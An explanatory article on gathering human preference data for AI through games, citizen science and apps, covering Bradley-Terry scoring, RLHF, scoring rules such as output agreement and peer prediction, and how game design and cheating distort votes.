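# Gamified data collection as a source of preference data for AI

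## What preference data are and how games collect them

Gamified data collection means gathering human judgments from people who are playing a game, volunteering for a science project or using a free app, rather than from paid annotators. AI developers use some of these judgments as preference data, which record the output a person chose from two or more. The outputs can be chatbot answers, generated images or anything else a model produces. Developers use these data to train and rank models.

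AI developers need preference data because nobody can write down a formula for a good poem or a kind tone. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but no program of that sort can settle which of two explanations is clearer, though people often can. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one. Players are therefore a plausible source of preference data, since choosing between two pictures takes seconds and no training.

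### From a click to a changed model

Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game for phones, lets players watch adverts in exchange for in-game currency, as many free games do. Zhou (2024), in *GameLabel-10K*, replaced some of those adverts with a small task. The player reads a text prompt, such as one for an alien on a rug in the style of a crayon drawing, looks at two images that a model made from it, and taps the better one. Each tap adds an entry to a dataset, which records the prompt, the two images, the winner and an anonymous player number. This is a pairwise comparison, a judgment that picks the better of two items.

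One comparison is worth very little. Many of them together can become scores, and the usual tool for that is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item a single number, so that the gap between two numbers gives the chance that people choose one item over the other. For items A and B with scores sA and sB:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(sB − sA))

Suppose 100 people compare two images and 60 of them choose A. The formula returns 0.6 when the gap sA − sB equals ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. The scores also predict choices between images that nobody compared. If B beats a third image, C, also by 60 to 40, then A's score is about 0.81 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 69% of people would choose A over C.

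That prediction can be wrong. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, and the example shows two of its weaknesses. First, a hundred votes give only an imprecise estimate of the gap, with a 95% range from roughly 0 to 0.8 even if a hundred different people cast them. Second, the same gap could come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards A, or from 60 who love A and 40 who can't stand it.

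Bradley-Terry scores are enough for a ranking. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) used them to rank four image generators from more than two million votes. But a model in training produces new outputs that no person has compared, so the developer trains a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would like them. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. For each pair in the dataset, the developer uses the reward model's current scores to compute P, the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person actually made, and adjusts the reward model to raise it. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, close to zero when the chosen output scores much higher, and large when it scores much lower.

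The AI model then writes new answers, which the reward model scores in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI model to favour answers that score well. A penalty keeps the AI model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are only trustworthy for outputs similar to the ones people compared. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained their reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

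Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use the AI model's own probabilities to compute the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. An output's score measures how much more likely the model is to produce it now than before training, so fitting the formula to the pairs raises the probability of the chosen outputs relative to the rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler code and more stable training. Zhou used a cruder method, training the image generator only on pictures that players had chosen.

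All of these methods assume that players tap the option they want. If players instead tap the brighter picture because it stands out on a small screen, the model learns to make bright pictures.

### Where the votes come from

A game with a purpose is one that people play for fun and that produces useful data as a by-product. The best-known early example is the ESP Game, in which two strangers scored points by typing the same word for an image. Later designers applied the idea to matters of taste. *Matchin* (Hacker and von Ahn, 2009) describes a game of the same name in which two players saw the same pair of images and each clicked the one they thought the other would prefer. *Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes a game that likewise rewarded players for agreeing on the best image for a search query. Matchin collected millions of judgments, but each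 is a guess about someone else's preference, so a player who loves an odd picture has a good reason to click the conventional one.

In citizen science, volunteers from the public collect or classify data for research. They get the sense of contributing to something worthwhile. The organiser usually records the volunteer's own judgment, and the volunteer has little to gain or lose by choosing one answer over another. Some citizen science projects are also games. In Foldit, players fold protein models for points, and scientists use the results. Projects that rely on goodwill can lose volunteers whenever the items get dull.

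Consumer apps are the most varied group, because their users came for something other than labelling. Some reward votes with in-game currency, money or, on the chatbot-ranking site Arena, free access to AI models. The war game Armchair Commander belongs here rather than among the games with a purpose, because playing it produces no labels; the labelling replaced an advert. Other apps ask for preferences without offering a reward. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows ChatGPT displaying two answers side by side for a user to choose between, and demonstration models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators often make several pictures at once and record which one the user selects; *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) is an open dataset of these choices.

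Some apps ask users nothing and instead log their behaviour, such as how long a conversation ran or whether the person came back the next day. Behaviour that a developer reads as a sign of liking is called an engagement signal. This is the type of data furthest removed from a preference, because time spent is not a choice between two outputs, and a long conversation may mean either that the user was delighted or that the chatbot kept getting it wrong.

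In paid annotation, by contrast, the organiser chooses the people, writes the instructions and pays for their time. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks and a good part of the early batches being discarded. Zhou put the cost of just under 10,000 labels at about $8 in lost advertising revenue. This gap explains the interest in games, although the two figures are not directly comparable, since judging long answers is much harder than tapping a picture and Zhou could not measure how free currency affected the game's other income.

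The organiser of a game gives up control over the players. Zhou suspects that many never read the prompt properly, and there was no chat room where they could be told to. Paying people, however, does not make their answers represent everyone's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as following the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

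### Labels, preferences and what agreement proves

Most of the early games collected labels, which have right answers, such as whether a picture contains a dog. When players cannot communicate, their agreement on a label is good evidence that it is correct. Suppose two players each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of their shared answers will be right. The organiser can therefore get more accurate labels than either player would give alone, without knowing any answers in advance.

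A preference has no right answer for players to converge on. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen output is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong or both good. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday requests. Users had picked a winner in 78.8% of them, but two outside annotators who looked at a sample of 50 found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases.

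In practice the two kinds of judgment overlap, and how much depends on the wording of the question. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked people which image they preferred, which was more plausible, and which better matched the caption. The caption question nearly has a right answer, while the preference question has none. On the same images, DALL-E 3 ranked second of the four generators for preference and last for plausibility. They used separate check questions, with answers the organiser already knew, to catch inattentive people. Zhou's check questions paired an image made from the prompt with one made from an entirely different prompt, and Zhou scored players' accuracy only on those pairs. A high score on check questions means that a player was paying attention, but it isn't evidence that the player's taste is correct or even settled.

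Agreement on a preference mainly shows that a taste is common among the people who answered. It may show less than that if the players were guessing at each other's choices or were all swayed by the same cue, such as length. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to ambiguity, interpretation and differing values as well as to error. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of building reward models, sorts human choices into objective and subjective ones and concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal. Even the screened and instructed contractors behind InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a similar figure in a game doesn't prove that the players were careless.

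A more telling check is to ask the same person twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded choices are not preferences. Some people answer without having an opinion, and others make one up on the spot from whatever is salient. Averaging over more people does not fix this, because averaging assumes there was an opinion to recover. They argue that a real preference should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording. In two existing datasets, they found that inconsistency was systematic rather than random, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

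*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers and then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6%, which is close to chance, when they had called it slightly better. These numbers are rough because only ten people took part, but they suggest that a dataset recording only the winner mixes firm choices with near-random ones. Repeat tests also can't detect differences in how people interpret the question, a limitation Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be just as consistent as someone who always takes it to mean "kind".

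### What to ask of any dataset

When running a game that collects preferences, or using a dataset from one, the first thing to consider is what earned players a reward. Matchin rewarded players for predicting a partner's choice. Armchair Commander rewarded accuracy on check questions, which left players free to follow their own taste on the ordinary pairs. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen do not report what their 144,292 participants got in return, so readers cannot judge what those people were trying to achieve.

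The number of labels doesn't show who answered or how much each person contributed. Zhou's collection has ten thousand labels, but only 188 people took part, and 16 of them did nearly half the labeling.

Organisers differ in how they process votes and how much they disclose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discards 151 of 972 judgments as incomplete or unreliable and uses only the "much better" choices to test models, which is defensible but leaves close calls out of the test. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026), which relies on the same commercial voting service as Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, reports unweighted votes, ten for each of 80 prompts, with filters for English and for adults. The large developers disclose much less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) finds no published preference data for OpenAI's GPT series, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose makers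 have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Collection methods also differ in what people agree to. Before their first pair, Zhou's players read in a short slideshow that their labels would go into a study, and they could decline and return to the war game. A chatbot user whose return visits become training data makes no such choice when the visits are recorded, so any agreement has to be obtained separately.

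## Choosing what players are rewarded for

Players in a scored game give the answers that earn them points. If they are asked which picture they like but earn points for voting with the majority, many will vote for the picture they expect to win. They aren't cheating, because the scoring rewards guessing what other people will say, and some will do it without noticing. The collector can't distinguish these guesses from preferences by looking at the data.

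### The ESP Game and the obvious word

The best evidence for this comes from image labels, where it is easier to see what went wrong. Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University launched the ESP Game in 2003. The game paired strangers, who each typed words for the same picture until they had one in common. Each pair had two and a half minutes to get through fifteen pictures. Google ran its own version, Google Image Labeler, from 2006 to 2011.

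Law and von Ahn's 2011 book *Human Computation* explains why the designers expected honest labels. The players could not talk to each other and shared only the picture, so they were most likely to match by typing words that described it. Rewarding matches discourages nonsense, but it also favours obvious words. A player who recognises an oak does better to type "tree", because the partner may not recognise the species.

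The designers foresaw that the same few words would keep coming up, so they added banned words. Once enough pairs had matched on a word for a given picture, the game displayed that word beside the picture and stopped rewarding it, so later pairs had to match on a different word.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, tested how much looking the game still required. They wrote a program that played against human partners without ever seeing the picture. All it had was the list of banned words and statistics on which labels tended to occur together. For each candidate word t it estimated

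P(t comes next | banned words) ∝ P(t) × the product, over each banned word s, of P(s is already present | t comes next)

and typed the most probable words first. When the banned words were "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched. Over 205 test games the program agreed with its partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of the 1,105 pictures that had at least one banned word.

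Those two figures imply that the program matched only about one time in ten on the 230 pictures without banned words. People still had to look at the pictures to produce the early labels. The program could then predict each further label, and nearly all its clues came from the banned words. Robertson and colleagues point out that the labels weren't wrong, but a label that a program can guess without seeing the picture is hardly worth a person's time. Of the 496 pictures that players had labelled "guy", 81% also carried the label "man", and more than a tenth of all banned words were colours.

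Players had better words to offer. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each typed word was, given the banned words, and found that a player's fifth and later words were on average about eight times less predictable than the first. But rounds usually ended with a match on the player's second or third word. Google tried to fix this by awarding 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a word was. The points were so loosely related to rarity that a program trying to maximize points would have opened with the same word as one trying to maximize matches 95% of the time.

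*The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems* (Jain and Parkes, 2009) summarises a model in which each player privately chooses how hard to think, and then in what order to type the words that come to mind. Low effort yields only common words such as "red" and "car", while high effort might also yield "Ferrari". If players care most about matching their partner, and after that about matching early, then making little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This holds however common or rare the words are. If players instead care more about matching on rare words than about matching quickly, low effort is no longer always an equilibrium, and high effort with the rarest words first can become one. The model takes these preferences as given, though. A designer can award extra points for rare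 words but can't be sure that players will care about the points.

Displaying banned words may steer players toward similar words. In *Don't Look Here* (Bodoff and Vaknin, 2013), forty volunteers played one of two versions of the game. One displayed the banned words from the start, and the other mentioned a banned word only if the player typed it. On a scale where "dog" and "animal" score 0.76 for similarity, players' suggestions averaged 0.21 in similarity to the banned words when the list was visible and 0.18 when it was hidden. The labels that each picture ended up with were also more alike when the list was visible, at 0.24 against 0.17. The 0.03 difference is small, and its 572 measurements came from only forty people, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Bodoff and Vaknin suggest that the visible words may have made players think of related words, or that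 players may have used the list as a hint about where their partner would look. Either effect would be a problem for a preference game that displays how earlier players voted.

The scoring rule affects which words players produce. When designers tried the ESP Game's rule on music, players gave up on 36% of the rounds, because matching on a single word is much harder for a tune than for a picture. Law and von Ahn describe the replacement, TagATune. Two players each hear a clip and describe it to the other, and both score if they correctly decide whether they are hearing the same one. This gives players a reason to describe their clips well, since a good description helps their partner. But because players could talk to each other, the data also contained greetings and other small talk, which the collectors had to remove.

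### What agreement can and cannot bring out

The ESP Game uses a scoring rule called output agreement, which rewards two players who cannot communicate for giving the same answer. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out what information this rule can elicit from strategic players. In their example, a player who recognises a woodcock in a picture may still type "bird", because the partner might not know the species. This can happen even when both players recognise it, since neither knows that the other does.

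"Bird" is safe because it is common knowledge, which means that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question and any pair of players, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, and a player who deviates alone earns less. But whatever only one player knows stays out of the data.

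Without assumptions about what the players know, no scoring rule that relies on their reports can make honesty strictly better for every picture. To prove this, Waggoner and Chen consider one expert among players who see nothing useful. The other players report the same thing whatever the picture is, so the expert's highest-scoring report is also the same for every picture. Waggoner and Chen also show that uninformative equilibria are practically unavoidable. For example, if everyone always clicks the left-hand picture, clicking left is the best response, and the agreement rate is 100%.

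Players rewarded for matching answers can also both reason their way to an answer they know is wrong. Suppose a hidden fact is either X or Y, and there are three possible situations. The fact is X in the first, which has a 40% chance, and Y in the second and third, which have chances of 35% and 25%. Ana can tell the first situation from the other two, so she always knows the answer. Ben can recognise only the third, and otherwise thinks X slightly more likely. When Ana sees that the answer is Y, she works out that there is a 58% chance (0.35 out of 0.60) that Ben doesn't know this and will say X, so she says X to match him. Ana therefore says X every time, and once Ben realises this, he does too. They win every round, although the true answer is Y 60% of the time and both are certain of it in a quarter of all rounds.

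Real players of a timed phone game learn from experience which answers tend to score, and this can lead them to the same result even though they don't reason through such chains.

### From labels to taste

An expert can know for a fact that a bird is a woodcock, but in a matter of taste, a player's private information is their own liking. What two strangers are most likely to share is a sense of what people in general like. Hacker and von Ahn's game Matchin asked for that general sense openly by telling players to guess their partner's choice. The question on the screen therefore matched what the points rewarded, which isn't true of many other collections.

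The game attracted tens of thousands of players. Hacker and von Ahn compared several algorithms for turning the votes into a single ranking of all the pictures, and proposed a new one for predicting individual players' choices. The Elo rating from chess is commonly used for this kind of data, and Luon, Aperjis and Huberman mention it as a way of ranking pictures in a matching game. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model to turn a gap in scores into a chance of winning, so, like that model, it can't distinguish a vote for a player's favourite from a vote for the picture the player expected to win.

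Hacker and von Ahn also found that a player's choices on a specially chosen set of pictures could predict the player's gender. This is a little surprising, because men and women would guess alike if everyone had the same idea of what a random partner likes. Some personal taste evidently affects the guesses, perhaps because people assume that others are like them. But because the pictures were picked to predict gender, the result is weak evidence of how much personal taste affects guesses about ordinary pictures.

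### How a forecast inflates a majority

Suppose that 60% of players like picture A and 40% like picture B. If everyone votes for their own favourite, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 0.41, as before. Now suppose the game instead rewards players for choosing the same picture as a partner, and half of the people who like B know that A is more popular. If they switch to A, the vote becomes 80 to 20 and the gap grows to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, although nobody's taste has changed. If everyone who likes B knows that A is more popular and switches, B gets no votes.

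| Share of B's fans who know A is more popular | Votes for A | Votes for B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| A quarter | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Half | 80% | 20% | 1.39 |
| Three quarters | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| All | 100% | 0% | No finite value |

If a share p of players like A, and a share k of B's fans vote for A because they know it is ahead, then A's share of the votes is p + k(1 − p). The votes alone aren't enough to work out p or k. An 80 to 20 result could mean that 80% of players like A and everyone votes honestly, or that 60% like A and half of B's fans vote for A because they want to win.

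As long as players are right about what is popular, A still comes out ahead, which may be enough for someone who only needs to know the winner. But the size of the gap matters when training a model. In RLHF, the ideal outcome is a model that produces each output with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If a model starts out equally likely to produce A or B and β is 1, honest votes would train it to produce A 60% of the time, and the inflated votes 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figures are 69% and 94%, so the inflated votes would leave the two in five people who prefer B seeing it only 6% of the time.

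When players are wrong about what is popular, the less popular option can even win the vote. Suppose 60% of players prefer A and 40% prefer B. If half of A's fans vote for B because they mistakenly believe that most people prefer it, and everyone else votes for their own favourite, A gets 30% of the votes and B gets 70%.

Sometimes the collector wants a forecast of what the majority prefers. A search engine has to put one picture first for everyone who types the same query, and Bennett and colleagues had this use in mind for their image-search game. The same goes for a magazine's cover or a navigation app's default voice. A forecast is the wrong thing to collect when different users can get different outputs, or when the collector wants to know whether a minority exists and how large it is, because the minority's preferences disappear from the data.

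The organiser can easily measure the distortion by randomly assigning players to two versions of the same pairs. One version asks for their own choice and awards no points, while the other awards points for a match. If the own-choice group splits 60 to 40 and the matching group 80 to 20, then k is (0.80 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.5. A few dozen pairs, each with a few hundred votes in both versions, would show whether the problem is serious. The estimate assumes that the own-choice group answers attentively and that players switch only towards the true favourite.

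### Other ways to reward players

The simplest alternative is to give everyone the same reward whatever they choose, or no reward at all. Waggoner and Chen mention this as the natural option for a collector who doesn't need honest answers to earn strictly more than any others. It gives players no reason to guess what others think, but also no reason to look at the pictures, since clicking the left-hand one every time is quicker and earns just as much. A flat reward therefore relies on players being willing to give the moment's attention that an honest answer takes. That seems reasonable for volunteers who enjoy the pictures, but much less so for someone who wants the currency and is waiting to get back to a war game.

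Rewarding players only for check questions, as Armchair Commander did, restores their reason to look at the pairs. But this requires questions with known answers, and there are few of those in matters of taste. A collector can't simply pay people according to how much their votes improve the model, either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and paying the people who compare chatbot answers, explains that the improvement arrives late, is noisy, and reflects everyone's votes together. The check questions therefore have to be lopsided pairs, like the ones Zhou used. Passing them takes attention, but a player who learns to spot them can look carefully at those pairs alone. If the organiser instead uses ordinary pairs with a strong majority as checks, the scheme goes back to rewarding players for agreeing with the crowd.

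Peer prediction is a family of rules that pay players by comparing their answers with other people's, arranged so that honesty is the best strategy even though nobody knows the right answer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for pairwise comparisons, with the training of language models as one of its intended uses. It works with three pictures and three players. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carl compares C with A. If Ana picks A, she should expect other people to find B easy to beat and A hard to beat. So her vote for A earns a bonus if Ben picks C over B, and a penalty if Carl picks C over A. Writing each vote as +1 or −1, with +1 for A in Ana's case and for C in the other two, her payment is

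Ana × Ben − Ana × Carl

If all three always click the first picture listed, the two terms cancel and Ana gets nothing, which is an improvement on output agreement. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest voting is an equilibrium under their assumptions, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone plays the same way gives a higher reward, though everyone gets the same reward if they all report the opposite of what they think. Ensuring that the necessary third picture is always available can take up to six times as many comparisons.

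The proof's weak point is its assumption that, before players look, the pictures seem equally likely to be popular. It also assumes that each player's reaction is a noisy reading of one shared order of merit. Under these assumptions, a player who likes B has no better evidence than her own reaction that others like B too. But suppose that, in the 60 to 40 example, Ana likes B and knows that A is more popular. Let C be exactly as popular as A, so that 60% of people pick C over B and 50% pick C over A. A vote for A now earns her 0.2 on average, and an honest vote for B loses her 0.2. The rule is good at catching people who don't look, but it can penalize honest votes from people who know that they are in the minority.

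Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, acknowledge that rewarding agreement can lead people to hide a view they expect few others to share. Under their rule, players rank several items and earn points for every pair that another player puts in the same order. With only two items, this is the rule used in Matchin. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that it rewards honesty if no item is a favourite in advance and each player is more likely than not to share a peer's view of any given pair. Honest answers shift the whole range of likely scores upwards, as well as the average, so the result also covers a player who only wants enough points for a badge.

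This narrows the case against Matchin's rule. Rewarding agreement distorts votes when players can tell what is popular from something other than their own reaction. A collector can remove some of those clues by hiding vote counts and model names. It can also shuffle and reword the answers for each player, as the 2026 paper suggests for preference data, so that players can't settle on always choosing the first. But players will still know that most people like sunsets, so the assumption that neither option is a favourite in advance often fails for pictures. It may be close to true for two chatbot answers to an obscure question.

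Other recent work faces similar problems. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to score language models rather than people. It identifies the assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs as the biggest practical barrier, and proposes using a large and diverse pool of participants to address it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) addresses the problem for people who label on their phones. So far the evidence is mostly mathematical. The two papers on comparisons tested their rules on simulated votes and on existing datasets, including one of people's sushi preferences, where honest answers still tended to earn more although the data did not fit the assumptions exactly. These results are encouraging, but a dataset can't show how people would behave once they know how the points work.

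The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, deals with minorities more directly. Each player gives two answers: their own choice, and a forecast of how everyone else will choose. A choice earns points according to

ln(actual share of votes / average forecast share)

where the average is a geometric one, and players earn further points for accurate forecasts. Suppose that 40% choose B but the average forecast was 30%. Then B earns ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, while A, at 60% against a forecast of 70%, earns ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. The rule pays for answers that are more common than people expected, so a minority answer can win. It encourages honesty because people who like B tend to think B more popular than others do, and so expect the average forecast to fall short. And if everybody already knows that the split is 60 to 40, both choices earn exactly zero. B's fans then gain nothing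 by being honest, but they lose nothing either, whereas output agreement would have punished them.

Chen and colleagues, in their 2024 review of earlier methods, object to the complicated reports that the truth serum requires. Making a forecast for every pair at least doubles a player's work, and entering percentages on a phone is tedious. The guarantee also depends on a large crowd with shared starting beliefs, and the game cannot award points until the other votes are in. Few players will understand the formula, so most would have to trust the organiser that honest answers earn the most points. A collector can still use the second question without the truth serum's rewards. Asking a sample of players what they think most people will choose shows how widely the majority's taste is known, and therefore how much damage a reward for agreement would do.

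The last option is to ask for no preferences and infer them from play. Smyth, Rafter and Banks (2015), in *A Game-with-a-Purpose for Recommender Systems*, built a Facebook game in which film posters floated across the screen and the player dragged each one onto a friend who might like it. A match earned

10 × (α × L + (1 − α)/(1 + M))

points, where L is 1 if the friend had already liked the film on Facebook and 0 if not, M is the number of times other players had made the same match, and α sets the balance between the two parts. With α at 0.5, a film the friend was known to like earned 10 points for the first player to match it. A film with no such record earned 5 points for the first player and only 1 for the fifth. So the game paid less for a match the more often others had made it, which is close to the opposite of output agreement.

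The game also used a friend's known likes to test how well each player knew that friend, measuring the share of the player's matches that were already among those likes. It then ranked new films for the friend by adding up the shares of everyone who had suggested each film. The game still recorded forecasts, but they were about one particular person and came from people who knew that person, so the data could preserve an unusual taste. The measure is flawed because every new suggestion lowers a player's share, even though the system needs new suggestions.

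Twenty-seven students tried it in three groups. Two were groups of friends, 21 people in all, who found more than 90% of the resulting recommendations satisfactory. The third was a group of six who did not know each other's tastes well, and they were satisfied with between 70% and 80%. All three groups gave about that same rating to recommendations that simply picked films similar to ones they already liked. Smyth and colleagues call this little more than a proof of concept, which is fair given that the comparison group had only six people. The approach also requires friends who know each other and an existing record of likes, and both are usually missing when people vote on new chatbot answers.

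### Choosing a rule

When collecting data on taste, it is usually best to start with a reward that doesn't depend on which option the player picks, and to include check questions so that players keep paying attention. This approach is easy to explain and requires no theory about what players believe. The organiser should also tell players that the ordinary pairs have no right answer and that their choice won't affect their points. Otherwise, people who have played other games will assume they are supposed to match other players' answers.

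Output agreement, which rewards players for matching each other's answers, makes sense when one output has to serve everybody, or when the question nearly has a right answer, such as which picture fits a caption. The dataset's publishers should then describe the votes as predictions of what other players would choose. They should also include a smaller set of votes on the same pairs, in which players chose their own favorite and earned no reward, so that later users can estimate how much the majorities are inflated. Without that set, a developer who trains a reward model on the data cannot correct for the inflation.

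Peer prediction is worth trying when careless clicking is the main worry, check questions are hard to write, and players can't tell which output is popular. A pilot with real players should come first. The truth serum suits a small, patient panel better than a phone game. Inference from play needs an independent record of what people like to test the inferences against.

With any scoring rule, the organiser can repeat Robertson and colleagues' experiment before launch by writing a program that plays without assessing the quality of the outputs. It might always click left, choose the longer answer, or follow the displayed vote count. If the program scores about as well as a person who does assess quality, players will find the same strategy, and the organiser should change the scoring before collecting any votes.

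## Designing the round and screening out careless or cheating players

A program that always clicks the left-hand picture does well in a matching game if both players see the same layout, but no better than chance if the game shuffles the pictures separately for each player. Simple changes like this to the design of a single round can fix many weaknesses in a game's scoring, but the design also affects what honest players pick.

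Bennett and colleagues at Microsoft explained nearly every design choice in Picture This, their image-search game. The game paired strangers and showed them the same search query, such as "microphone", and the same images in different random orders. Each player clicked the best image for the query. If they chose the same image, both earned one point for every image on the screen, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they didn't, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. A game started with three images and ended after two minutes or at 100 points. Players could trade points for T-shirts, music, software and computer hardware. *Picture This* (2009), a short demonstration paper by Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, reports that the game had been public for about a year and that other researchers could use its preference data.

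### Choosing and arranging the pictures

The candidates for each query were the search engine's top 50 results. In about a third of rounds, the game drew images from these at random. In the rest, it drew one image at random and then added others that players had chosen about as often. Close contests are more informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one vote adds about a score gap is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a given image wins. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one image wins nine times in ten, so a vote on the even pair gives nearly three times as much information. The random rounds helped to place all 50 images in a single order and were easier for players.

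When images are matched by strength, a plain win rate underrates those that often face strong opponents, because they lose more often than images compared with weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by taking the opponent's score into account. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen avoided the problem by comparing each image with all 12 images that the other three generators had made from the same prompt, with 26 votes on every pair. This treats the generators equally, but it uses as many votes on obvious comparisons as on close ones.

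Showing more images yields more comparisons per click, since someone who picks one image out of five has preferred it to four others. Bennett and colleagues turned about 5.2 million choices, collected over 34 days on 427 queries, into about 18 million pairwise preferences this way. The larger number overstates the evidence, because a player who clicks the first good image may barely have looked at the rest, and one careless click produces several bad comparisons. Zhou tried showing four images in Armchair Commander but went back to two because players on phones couldn't make out details such as warped hands.

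Position affects people's choices even when there are only two options. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied the people who label results for Microsoft's search engine Bing. In one test, 1,000 untrained people saw two copies of the same results page, one on a white background and one on a neon green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Experienced judges, who gave more than 50,000 preferences on around 5,000 pairs, favoured the left by only about 2%. Most players of a phone game are more like the untrained group.

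Putting each option on the left half the time stops position from favouring either one, and in this case gives green 26.5%. But the votes that depend on position still count, and because they split evenly, they pull every result towards 50–50. If 11% of people click whatever is on the left, then 21% prefer green and 68% prefer white, so green's share among people with a real preference is about 24%.

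The order of the rounds can matter too. Thomas and colleagues found that, on a five-point scale, a person's second rating was more likely than later ones to match their first, an effect that faded after about ten ratings. They didn't test this on choices between two options, but shuffling the pairs for each player is an easy precaution.

Players also need something to do when they like neither option. Picture This had a "no good image" button, but two players who both pressed it earned nothing, so that cheats couldn't collect points by pressing it every time. The button accounted for less than 1% of choices, but pressing it meant giving up any chance of points, so the low figure doesn't show that the other rounds contained a good image. Bennett and colleagues recorded each press as a win for an imaginary "neutral" image over everything on the screen, and each ordinary click as a win for the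 clicked image over the neutral one. This gives the scores a reference point that the Bradley-Terry model otherwise lacks, since players would rather reject an image that scores below neutral than choose it.

Zhou tried a tie button and removed it because some players pressed it even when one image was clearly better. Without the button, a player who likes both images equally has to pick one at random, and the dataset records the pick as a preference. Zhou collected several votes on some pairs so that indifference would appear as an even split, but only about 1,100 of the roughly 6,800 pairs got more than one vote. The organiser could instead keep the button, count how often each player presses it on check questions where a tie is never the right answer, and ignore ties from players who press it there.

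Picture This hurried its players with a two-minute clock and a notice that appeared when their partner had already chosen and was waiting. Bennett and colleagues thought this did little harm in image search, where people decide at a glance, but warned that documents may need more careful examination. The same concern applies to chatbot answers. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen instead slowed players down by setting a minimum time for each task and making anyone who answered faster wait five seconds. For questions about captions, the caption appeared one word at a time, and players couldn't select an image until they had confirmed that they had read it. Delays like these remove the benefit of rushing, but a bored player can still wait and then click at random.

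### Points, partners and cheats

The points in Picture This had real value, and players discussed ways of cheating on message boards. One worry was random clicking. Suppose two players both click at random among k images. Whichever image the first player clicks, the second has a 1/k chance of clicking the same one, and a match earns k points. On average they earn

k × (1/k) = 1 point per round

whether there are two images or nine. Honest partners matched in 49% of rounds and saw about 3.5 images on average, so they earned roughly 1.7 points per round. The more images there are, the more honest partners gain over random ones, as long as they keep matching.

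Prizes depended on points per minute. An honest pair would earn about 17 points in an average game of about ten rounds, while two programs that each clicked once a second would reach 100 points in about 100 seconds. Bennett and colleagues therefore added three defences against programs. Players occasionally had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is hard for a machine. The site ran bot-detection software on everything players did in the game. Some queries were check questions, for which a person had confirmed that one image was obviously best. A wrong answer to one of these marked the player as a possible cheat.

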